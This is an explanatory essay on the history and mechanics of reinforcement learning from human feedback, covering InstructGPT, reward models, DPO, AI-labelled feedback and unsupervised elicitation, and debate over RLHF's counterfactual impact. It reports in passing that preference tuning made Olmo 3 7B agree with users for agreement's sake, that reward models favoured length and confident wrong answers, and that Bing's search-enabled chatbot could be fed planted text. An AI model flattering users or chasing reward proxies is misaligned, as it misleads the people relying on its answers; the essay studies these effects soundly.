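To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of a few labelers, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, which shows that it had not. The main labelers were also told to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The result doesn't show that users elsewhere would agree, because the second group came from the same hiring companies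 and most of the first were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

GPT-3.5, the judge in the 2024 reproduction, contributed no labels and agreed with the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model on 77 percent of pairs. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human feedback collected in much the same way, so its judgments may well reflect the preferences of similar labelers.

Judges can also reward length and style instead of substance. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 preferred the PPO models' summaries more often the longer they were, but could not tell whether it favored length itself or the longer summaries were better. When they rescaled the rewards in one variant of their training, the summaries got shorter and the overall win rate dropped. Among summaries of equal length, the variants with and without rescaling did about equally well, so the change in length could account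 for the drop.

InstructGPT learned to hedge even when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favor hedging because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers had good reason to prefer the hedge here, since plain GPT-3 had answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet. Even so, the learned reward taught InstructGPT a fault that answers written by contractors probably would not have.

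The 2020 supervised models look competent by the standards of the time, so the learned reward's advantage probably didn't come from weak baselines. When trained on news instead of Reddit posts, the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored slightly better on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, than the best published system of mid-2019. An accident with number formats put the Reddit versions at a small disadvantage, but the team judged it to be worth less than a 20 percent difference in model size, far below the tenfold difference between the models being compared.

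InstructGPT's gain over its SFT model may be partly due to more human data. Contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts but ranked answers to about 33,000, so the reward stage added human work as well as a different kind of training. Adding examples regardless of kind would not have closed the gap, because the FLAN and T0 models, trained on a million examples, did worse than the SFT model. It is unknown whether another 20,000 good answers from the same contractors would have closed it. In 2022 the SFT model was close to the best built by imitation, but LIMA and its successors later showed that careful selection of examples could make SFT better than people had thought.

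### A reward model or just the comparisons?

Even if the whole gain came from human comparisons, a separate reward model may not have been necessary. The 2020 summarization experiments help separate the effect of the reward model from that of the reinforcement learning that used it. Best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n summaries without changing the language model, matched PPO's quality at the same average reward, so most of the gain came from the reward model's scores. PPO trained the language model to produce high-scoring summaries directly, which removed the need to generate and discard hundreds of them for each post.

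DPO goes further and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. For the best policy π\* under a KL penalty, the reward of an answer equals β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) plus a constant. DPO defines a score in the same way from the policy π that it is training,

s(y) = β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

and puts this into the Bradley-Terry rule in place of a reward model's score. The constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. Training then adjusts the policy until the rule's predictions fit people's choices. In effect, the policy doubles as its own reward model.

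Huang and colleagues tested DPO against an ordinary reward model using the same comparisons in the same order, at three model sizes and with four random seeds. DPO's built-in score predicted held-out human choices less accurately every time. They suggest that one cause is the size of the change DPO needs. At their β of 0.05, giving summary A a lead of 1 point over B means multiplying A's odds relative to B by about 485 million, which takes changes to many tokens at once. A reward model represents the same preference by raising a single output number by 1.

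A model that predicts human choices less accurately doesn't necessarily write worse summaries, so its lower accuracy is only indirect evidence for using a separate reward model. A more basic advantage of a reward model is that it can score text nobody has labeled. The 2020 policy trained on about 15 of its own summaries for every human comparison. DPO learns only from pairs in which someone has already chosen the better response.

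Recent open pipelines have nonetheless dropped the separate reward model. Two series from the Allen Institute for AI, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, are documented well enough to show where training now uses the preference comparisons.

| Pipeline | How it uses comparisons | What supplies the reward in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | To fit a separate reward model | The reward model |
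| Tülu 3, 2024 | DPO, after SFT | A program that checks answers |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | DPO, after SFT | A program that checks answers |

The comparisons also contain less human judgment than they used to. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 260,000 pairs for the ordinary chat version of Olmo 3 7B, more than for any OpenAI project of 2020 or earlier. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), about half of these came from a heuristic that takes the winning answer from a stronger model and the losing one from a weaker model. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged most of the others. In this pipeline, a large chat model does part of the job that a reward model did in 2022, but it judges responses once, before training, instead of throughout training.

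Measurements between the training stages give a mixed picture of what the comparisons contribute. *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' report, notes that earlier open models tuned on preferences did well on chat evaluations but lagged on math and on instructions that a program can check. This fits the InstructGPT results, where people's preference for the model's answers rose steeply while its scores on public benchmarks fell. Preference tuning also led to longer answers in Apertus and more unsafe ones in Olmo 3 7B. In Olmo 3 7B, the DPO stage more than doubled the rate at which the model agreed with users for the sake of agreeing, and later reinforcement learning did not undo this. Pairs from the stronger-and-weaker heuristic made this worse than pairs judged by GPT-4.1 did, so part of the problem was how the developers had chosen the winners.

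We can't tell from either pipeline what a reward model fitted to human choices would have added in the same place, because neither included one. Their developers may have left it out mainly to save money. PPO usually keeps three or four networks in memory and generates new answers throughout training. In 2020, training one 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer with PPO took the equivalent of a single GPU running for about 320 days. DPO needs only the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy and a set of comparisons collected beforehand.

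## How much of the reward model comes from pretraining

A reward model for language is a pretrained network trained a little further on human comparisons, so some of its accuracy may come from what the network had already learned about good writing. The gains from training against that reward may therefore not be due entirely to human feedback.

### One new layer on a pretrained network

Ziegler and colleagues needed a reward model that understood language, so they gave GPT-2 a new last layer. GPT-2 turns a text into a list of 1,280 numbers, its internal state after the last token, and the new layer converts that list into a score:

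r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

h(x, y) is the list for prompt x and answer y, and w is a list of 1,280 weights that start at random values. The score is the sum of the numbers in h(x, y), each multiplied by its weight. The network had 774 million parameters, so only about one in 600,000 was new at the start of training. Training then adjusted all the parameters in a single pass through the labels.

If some combination of the 1,280 numbers already tracks how happy a passage is, training on the labels only has to find that combination, which may be why 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks trained to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples.

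They also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but this failed. The policy trained on 2 million continuations and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, so the reward model could keep up only by reusing the same labels until it overfitted. They used two separate copies of GPT-2 instead. In the runs that collected labels throughout, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from the pretrained network and a new random layer.

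In RLHF, pretraining gives the policy its ability to write and the reward model its ability to read. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* also used the reward model to initialize PPO's value network, which estimates the score a partly written answer will end up with, so pretraining contributed to that network too.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues added a middle stage, training their reward models first on ordinary text, then on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on their crowdworkers' choices. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had studied the middle stage as a way to reduce the need for human labels. That stage makes the boundary between pretraining and human feedback harder to draw, because Stack Exchange and Reddit let readers vote on what others write.

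### Larger networks or more labels

If a reward model gets most of its accuracy from pretraining, a better pretrained network should help more than extra labeled comparisons. In 2020, an OpenAI team trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on varying numbers of comparisons. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 percent, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1 percent. Over the whole range, those rates imply a gain of about 11 points from a network 81 times as large and about 3 points from eight times as many comparisons.

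The larger reward models also transferred better to a new kind of text. After training only on comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter model agreed with labelers' choices between news summaries 62.4 percent of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed 66.5 percent of the time. Labelers agreed with one another 66.9 percent of the time.

Bai and colleagues found the opposite balance. Their reward models had 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and on the helpfulness comparisons their accuracy roughly followed

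accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds about twice as much accuracy as doubling the network. A developer who wanted to match the effect of twice as many labels would need a network about 4.4 times as large. In OpenAI's results, by contrast, doubling the network was worth about as much as tripling the labels.

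Anthropic doesn't give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds 1.0 point, almost the same as at OpenAI, and doubling the network adds only 0.5. The two projects' results would then differ only in the effect of network size.

Noisy labels may be one reason larger networks add little to a reward model's accuracy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time. If both groups were equally reliable, each would pick the better answer about 75 percent of the time, so even a perfect reward model could predict a crowdworker's choice only that often. A model that already predicts 72 percent of those choices has little to gain from a larger network.

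Accuracy may also not change with model size at a steady rate. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on OpenAI's 2020 comparisons, accuracy changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggest this could be because a model with about 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. OpenAI's figure of 1.8 percent per doubling could therefore be an average that includes a sharp change.

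Size is also an imperfect measure of pretraining, because a larger network both starts with more knowledge and has more capacity to learn from labels. A better test would be to train a network of the same size from random weights on the same comparisons.

### Replacing the labelers

If some pattern in a pretrained model's internal state already tracks whether a person would like an answer, human labels would only have to identify that pattern, not teach the reward model what a good answer is. A few written instructions might identify it as well as thousands of comparisons. Most of the reward model's accuracy would then come from pretraining, and developers should be able to manage without labelers.

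In 2020, the probabilities that OpenAI's supervised model gave to summaries barely predicted which ones people liked, and making the model larger did not reliably help. This seems to count against the idea that much of the reward model comes from pretraining. But those probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a summary. A person who writes dull summaries may still recognize a good one, and a language model might likewise do better if asked directly which of two summaries is better.

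Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method, which Lambert describes as one form of AI feedback, limited human guidance on harmful requests to a short list of written principles. A model used the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers to such requests, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model on its choices. Anthropic reported that the resulting assistant explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading them. But people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and the model that rewrote its answers had already been through RLHF, so the experiment does not show what pretraining alone could have supplied.

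*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares human and AI labels more directly. In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an existing language model, rather than a person, compares the responses, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. The researchers trained policies both ways on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found that they performed comparably.

"RLAIF vs. RLHF" also reported that RLAIF could beat an SFT baseline when the model comparing the answers was the same checkpoint as the initial policy. No person judged the answers, so the comparisons could not have added any information beyond the instructions given to the labeling model. The SFT model must have been able to judge answers better than it wrote them, and reinforcement learning turned some of that judgment into better writing.

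This is good evidence that a model can have learned more about quality than its own answers show. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in particular, because the model had also been through SFT. A labeling model that a developer buys or downloads may also have been through RLHF, in which case earlier human comparisons have influenced its choices.

AI labels also have different errors from human ones. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) represents the two kinds of score as

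human score = R\*(x) + ε

AI score = R\*(x) + δ(x)

R\* is the true quality of an answer, ε is random noise with an average of zero, and δ is a bias that depends on the answer, such as favoring long or confident text. Averaging 100 human scores would cut the noise to a tenth, but averaging any number of AI scores would not remove δ.

Human scores also need a bias term, δ. OpenAI's 2019 labelers consistently favored copied sentences, and more labels from the same people would have taught the model to copy more reliably. The more important difference between human and AI labelers may be that an AI labeler's bias can match the policy's own when both come from the same pretrained model.

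### A reward model trained without human labels

AI feedback usually relies on a model that has already been through post-training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to get labels from a model that had only been pretrained. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another.

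Take four claims:

- lying is more harmless than honesty
- honesty is more harmless than lying
- cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code
- writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests

Each claim gets the label true or false, and the first two can't both be true, nor can the last two. A model that has read a great deal about honesty and cheating will find it easy to predict that the fourth claim is true if it is told that the second is. Labels that fit one familiar idea therefore support one another. If D is the set of labeled examples, ICM gives it the score

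U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

P(D) adds up the log-probability that the pretrained model gives each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two. Without I(D), the search can give every example the same label, which is very predictable but useless.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time. It always keeps a change that raises U, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

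Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 base models on three kinds of judgment.

| Judgment | Base model with a prompt | Trained on correct or human labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? | 48% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a misleading question true? | 60% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 50% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

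The last row is the relevant one for reward models. The test counted a choice as right if it agreed with the majority of four people, and the model trained on ICM's labels did slightly better than one trained on people's choices. The comparison puts the human labels at a little disadvantage, because just one person labeled each training example. Even so, a model trained without any human comparisons predicted the majority's choice 68 percent of the time.

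Models also learned more from ICM's labels than the labels' accuracy would suggest. Wen and colleagues made another set of labels that was equally accurate but had its errors scattered at random, and models learned much less from it. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own concept of a correct answer, as one would expect if the labels only pointed to a concept it already had.

They then trained two reward models from the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, each on 5,000 pairs of answers. One used production-grade human labels, and the other used labels that a variant of ICM assigned to the claim that one output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. They used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

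The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code. This is the strongest evidence in this area that human comparisons may be unnecessary, but the scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus. If that model shares a bias with Sonnet's pretrained network, it would favor the assistant trained on Sonnet's own judgments.

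Earlier human feedback may also have influenced Sonnet through chatbot conversations from the web in its pretraining text. Wen and colleagues say that their production data was not in that text, which rules out memorized answers but not this indirect influence.

The newest figures on size and data come from their tests of reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The table shows the average accuracy of reward models trained with ICM, without human labels.

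| Pretrained network | 512 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Moving from Haiku to the stronger Sonnet added 10 or 11 points, and using ten times as many pairs added 5 or 6. Training on 5,000 pairs labeled by ICM instead of 512 human labels made the reward model 15.2 percent better for Haiku and 6 percent better for Sonnet.

Compared with 5,000 human labels, ICM still did slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. Most of the difference seems to come from hard cases. On a difficult set of chat comparisons and another of math comparisons, nearly all the reward models performed close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on the human labels reached 0.66. Those labels taught Sonnet something that ICM could not draw out, but they did not do the same for Haiku, so their value depended on the network that learned from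 them.

### What reward models inherit

If labels mostly identify something the network already represents, two reward models trained on the same labels but starting from different networks may reward different things. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found this in open models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

They began with ten leading reward models from RewardBench. For a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in a model's vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work they had found that a Gemma reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama reward model scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

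A broader test used 54 versions of the prompt and a list of 263 words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The effect was medium-sized.

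The difference existed before any reward modeling. Small pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to such words, and so did the versions that Meta and Google had trained to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues also calculated the reward that would turn one model into the other, using the same relation between rewards and probabilities as DPO and giving little weight to words that neither model would use. In all 21 pairs of instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models they compared, the reward for turning Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", and the gap mostly widened with model size.

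They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few thousand steps, as the Llama model raised its scores for words such as "families" and the Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

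The gap shrank as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 comparisons or more, which is more than OpenAI collected for Reddit summaries in 2020. Even 100,000 did not close the gap between either family and Alibaba's Qwen. Another group's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that group used a method designed to preserve the pretrained network's ability to write, which may also have preserved its biases.

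These tests are narrow because they mostly used one-word answers. How a reward model ranks "Love" against "Freedom" is weak evidence of whether it can recognize a good explanation of a tax form. Christian and colleagues also infer effects on finished assistants from the highest-scoring words. But the tests do show directly that the choice of pretrained network affects a reward model's values when the labels are the same.

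The bias can also enter through both the reference model and the reward model. Suppose the reference model produces "Love" four times as often as "Freedom", and a reward model built from the same network scores "Love" 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.2, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and produces "Love" about 11 times as often. A reward model from a different family might have lowered those odds instead, so building both models from one network removes a possible check on the bias.

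Bai and colleagues found a related pattern in 2022 when they measured how strongly their assistants associated 76 occupations with men or women. The associations after RLHF correlated very strongly with those of the original language model. The team could not tell whether this was a limit of RLHF or of their comparison data, which covered helpfulness and harm, not gender.

### What the labels and the method still add

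These results are further evidence that much of a reward model comes from pretraining, but they weaken the claim that pretrained models already represent what people prefer. Llama and Gemma rank values differently, so at least one ranking must be wrong, and training on the comparisons moved the two rankings closer together. Labels matter most when the pretrained network doesn't already capture something people want.

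To show this limit, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes poems about the sun and built pairs of poems in which the better one always mentioned the word "sun". ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the idea of a good poem implies that rule. A few human choices could have revealed it. Ziegler and colleagues had found a more ordinary example in 2019, when they compared a policy trained on 5,000 human choices of happy text with one trained on a classifier of Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the first 77 percent of the time, so the ready-made classifier was a poor substitute for asking them which text they thought was happy.

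Whether labels point to a concept the pretrained model already has or teach it a new one is partly a matter of degree. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any labels. Methods such as ICM look for the behavior that is most probable under that prior. In an idealized case, if the prior gives people's notion of quality a probability of 1 in 1,000, singling it out takes about 10 bits, or about 29 well-chosen comparisons at the 0.35 bits per comparison estimated earlier for noisy labels. A stranger preference would have a lower prior probability and need more comparisons. Real projects need far more labels, so their training must use them much less efficiently than the ideal.

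A reward model can learn from labels only what the labelers know. In an example Bai and colleagues wrote, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted not knowing, and the other gave a fluent explanation that wrongly said a candidate needs at least 250 electoral votes. Their reward model strongly preferred the fluent answer. The team had not expected crowdworkers to check facts, and they often chose answers with web links that did not work. Human labels can even limit a model's accuracy on tasks that people judge poorly. Wen and colleagues asked people which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right about 60 percent of the time, and a model trained with ICM was right 79.7 percent of the time.

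People are still needed without the comparisons. Somebody has to write a constitution, and the phrase "more helpful, harmless, and honest" is a human choice of values, even though it could carry at most a few hundred bits. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check whether a model interprets a constitution as they intended. A written principle can also be much more efficient than comparisons, since one sentence about poems and the sun would have solved the problem that ICM could not. But that sentence would only work because pretraining taught the model what the words mean, so the example doesn't settle how to divide the credit between pretraining and the written principle.

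The case that the learned reward matters is stronger than the case that human labels matter. Constitutional AI, standard RLAIF and the Claude experiment all dropped some or all of the human comparisons, but each still trained a reward model and optimized a policy against it.

Even the separate reward model may be optional. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also tested having an existing language model score the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning, and this did better than first training a reward model on AI comparisons. That makes it harder to credit the 2017 recipe with the result, since this version used neither human comparisons nor a network fitted to them. The policy still trained against a reward, though, and in the experiment where a model labeled answers for a copy of itself, that training made the copy write better than it had after SFT.

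## What the 2017 bet on learned rewards contributed

Christiano and colleagues designed their 2017 system for robots and video games, and OpenAI later rebuilt it around pretrained language models. Some parts of the design are still in use, and others were dropped. Whether usable assistants would have arrived without the 2017 work is a separate question, because someone else might have supplied the same parts.

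### Which parts survived

| Part of the 2017 method | What became of it in language-model training |
|---|---|
| People compare outputs instead of scoring them | Survived, though AI models now make many of the comparisons |
| The Bradley-Terry rule turns choices into scores | Survived, including inside DPO |
| The policy trains against a learned reward, so people need not judge every output | Survived in RLHF, though some recent open pipelines have dropped it |
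| People give new labels throughout training | Became labels in batches |
| Both networks start from random weights | Gave way to pretrained networks |
| Several reward networks average their scores | Mostly disappeared |
| People label the pairs on which those networks disagree | Mostly disappeared |

The 2017 team chose comparisons because people could compare clips much more consistently than they could score them. In tests with a simulated labeler on the robot tasks, the reward network also learned much better from comparisons than from each clip's true total reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

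Ziegler and colleagues ran into the same problem with text. An early version of their project asked labelers to rate continuations from 1 to 10. Good labelers often used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the policy improved. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Asking labelers to pick the best of four continuations avoided these problems and let them judge more continuations for each prompt they read.

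The Bradley-Terry rule extends easily to four options. If their scores are r₁ to r₄, the chance that a labeler picks option b is

P(b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

An answer that scores 1 point above each of three rivals would win about 48 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent against a single rival.

The learned reward saved less human work in language than it had in robotics. Christiano and colleagues estimated that it cut human interaction by a factor of about 1,000. In 2019, each policy generated 2 million continuations, or 400 for every human choice in the style tasks and 33 for every choice in the summarization tasks. By 2020 the ratio was about 15 to one, which is still a large saving.

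Comparisons, the Bradley-Terry rule and learned rewards all work without pretraining, as the 2017 experiments with simulated robots showed. On language tasks they need pretraining in practice, because an untrained policy writes only random tokens and an untrained reward model would have to learn the language from the comparisons alone.

### Why ensembles did not carry over

The 2017 system trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the labels, and averaged their scores. It generated ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see, then showed people the pairs on which the networks disagreed most.

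The method relies on distinguishing two causes of uncertainty. Labelers may be split over a pair of summaries, in which case one more label adds little information, or the model may have been trained on few similar pairs, in which case a label adds a lot. A single reward model may predict a preference probability near one half in both cases. Separately trained networks should all predict about one half for the first pair, but their predictions should differ for the unfamiliar one.

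Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether selecting comparisons by how much reward models disagree helps for language. They made several reward models from one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, giving each its own random last layer and training it on its own random half of the labels. They selected 4,096 of OpenAI's summary comparisons to train on, choosing each time among 16 random candidates. Selecting the pair on which the models disagreed most did no better than selecting at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

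To find out why, they trained a model on all the labels and used it in place of the labelers, so that they knew the correct probability for every pair. Disagreement among the reward models correlated only weakly with their errors, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36.

Gleave and Irving suspect that copies of a single pretrained network are too alike. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each copy stays close to the pretrained model, but for the same reason the copies share its mistakes. They suggest training several smaller pretrained models instead. Christian and colleagues later found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma rank values differently after training on the same labels, which fits this explanation.

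Pretraining may not be the whole explanation, though. Choosing questions by disagreement among reward networks had given poor or mixed results even with robots and Atari games, where the networks learned from scratch. An ensemble of three also triples the compute needed for scoring, which matters far more for networks with billions of parameters than for the tiny reward networks of 2017.

Disagreement among reward models might also have replaced the KL penalty, by steering the policy away from answers with uncertain scores. The policy could then have moved further from its reference model on tasks unlike anything in pretraining. But this would work only if disagreement were a good sign of error, and developers have kept the penalty.

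### Would others have built it anyway?

A method's contribution is what it did in the systems that used it, while its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a town builds a bridge a year before the county would have built one in the same place, the bridge carries all the traffic, but only the first year's crossings depended on the town's decision.

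Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, discussed the counterfactual impact of his work in an early 2023 essay. By his account, most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He considered using only simulated feedback until Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that feedback from real people would make a more compelling demonstration. He saw RLHF as a first step toward having AI systems help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone.

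Christiano is confident that someone would have built RLHF later, when it mattered commercially. His example is John Schulman, whose team he credits with ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and was the lead author of the papers that introduced PPO and the algorithm that trained the 2017 robots. He turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thinks he would have done so even without the 2017 work, and would then have built RLHF or something equally good.

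One critic found this example unconvincing. Schulman also cared about safety, and the critic suspected that he would have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it removed an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. The critic's argument about independence was stronger. Apart from OpenAI, Anthropic was the only lab focused on capabilities that the critic knew to have an RLHF pipeline, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Schulman worked at OpenAI too, so his team's use of RLHF can't show that people with no connection to the 2017 project would have arrived at it.

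There is some evidence from outside that circle. Ziegler and colleagues cite another 2019 paper, in which Böhm and colleagues learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations and optimized it with reinforcement learning. Earlier machine translation projects had used human ratings as rewards. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same approach as Akrour and colleagues, who had learned rewards from comparisons in 2012 and 2014. That work covered small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom and features written by hand. The 2017 paper made the approach work with deep networks on much harder tasks.

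The idea was available, and at least one other group was applying it to text by 2019. That group may have been following the 2017 paper, in which case its work isn't independent evidence. It seems very likely that someone would have built RLHF for language models without the 2017 paper, but nobody can say with confidence how much later.

Christiano also expected that developers might eventually stop collecting new labels. He and his colleagues had discussed the possibility that a model's own predictions of human judgments would become good enough to replace them. Wen and colleagues came close to this when they trained a reward model from Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. If such methods keep improving, the need to collect many thousands of comparisons may turn out to have been temporary, caused by the limits of the pretrained models of the time.

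### Would cruder methods have served?

Christiano argued that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF, and that various hacks could fix many of the obvious problems. Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, with supervised fine-tuning on the answers that human reviewers rated highest.

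Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Someone who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, and said the big improvement had come with text-davinci-002. Another user had been unimpressed by that model's conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better.

These impressions are hard to interpret. Both models were built on a newer base model than the original GPT-3, so the big improvement in text-davinci-002 reflected better pretraining as well as SFT. The two models may also have had different training data. And text-davinci-002 went beyond pure imitation, because training on the answers that reviewers rated highest is a kind of best-of-n with people in place of the reward model. Its training kept the 2017 idea of having people judge the system's outputs and dropped only the network that learns from those judgments.

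A participant in an online discussion of OpenAI's 2020 summarization work suggested a simpler method that needs no reward model. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, a person could mark the wrong word, and training could lower its probability directly. A comparison applies to the whole text, so a reward model must work out from many examples which words people disliked. Marking words would suit factual errors like the one about Paris, but it would do less for a summary that leaves out the main point, where no single word is wrong. The 2020 feedback models had improved most in coverage, which involves this second kind of problem.

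The critic who doubted the Schulman example pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. Relying on another commenter's guess, the critic believed Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF. ChatGPT had faced months of hostile users with much less trouble, so the critic concluded that a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell.

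Others replied that the Bing chatbot repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not, which suggested that Microsoft had simply done SFT badly. The chatbot could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find. Because there were so many differences and the account of its training was only a guess, the case provides little evidence about RLHF.

One participant raised a good question about what to measure, suggesting that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones, and companies decide whether to release a product partly by its worst answers. The results from Olmo 3 7B don't support this as a general rule, since SFT alone removed nearly all the model's unsafe answers. But that test used a fixed set of requests and didn't include users who keep trying until something works.

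### Did RLHF make ChatGPT a success?

The same critic attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, arguing that it was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months and set off a race between Microsoft and Google. If RLHF was responsible, safety researchers did a lot to speed up commercial AI.

Christiano replied that the base model had also improved considerably since GPT-3. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk with ordinary users and made it very easy to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained with SFT on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

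The order of events partly supports him. InstructGPT was trained with RLHF and was available to developers early in 2022, but it drew no public reaction comparable to ChatGPT's. OpenAI also released text-davinci-003 a few days before ChatGPT, and one user found the two about equally capable. RLHF was therefore not enough to make a language model popular. It is harder to know whether ChatGPT could have been popular without RLHF, because OpenAI never released the SFT-only version.

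Christiano and the critic disagreed less about ChatGPT's total effect than about RLHF's share of it. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept a figure of that size. But he thought much of the attention would have come anyway, probably with GPT-4 at the latest.

### If pretraining did it all, why was there no assistant in 2020?

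GPT-3 came out in 2020, but OpenAI had no general assistant until 2022. Labelers usually preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with a good prefix, although the two had the same base model. GPT-3 with that prefix did about as well against InstructGPT as the SFT model did, which gives some support to the view that pretraining had already produced the abilities and GPT-3 needed only a good prompt. But more pretraining alone would have been a very expensive way to close the gap with InstructGPT, since labelers preferred even a much smaller InstructGPT to plain GPT-3.

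However, the dates don't show that a learned reward was the missing ingredient, because OpenAI already had both a large pretrained model and a working version of RLHF in 2020, when it published its summarizers trained on learned rewards. Christiano recalls that some of his colleagues then began applying the method to OpenAI's products, in the effort that led to InstructGPT. They needed demonstrations and rankings for the full range of customer requests, which the work on Reddit posts hadn't supplied.

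InstructGPT's SFT stage and LIMA both suggest that SFT on a broad set of requests might have been enough for a usable assistant, though LIMA had the advantage of coming after ChatGPT.

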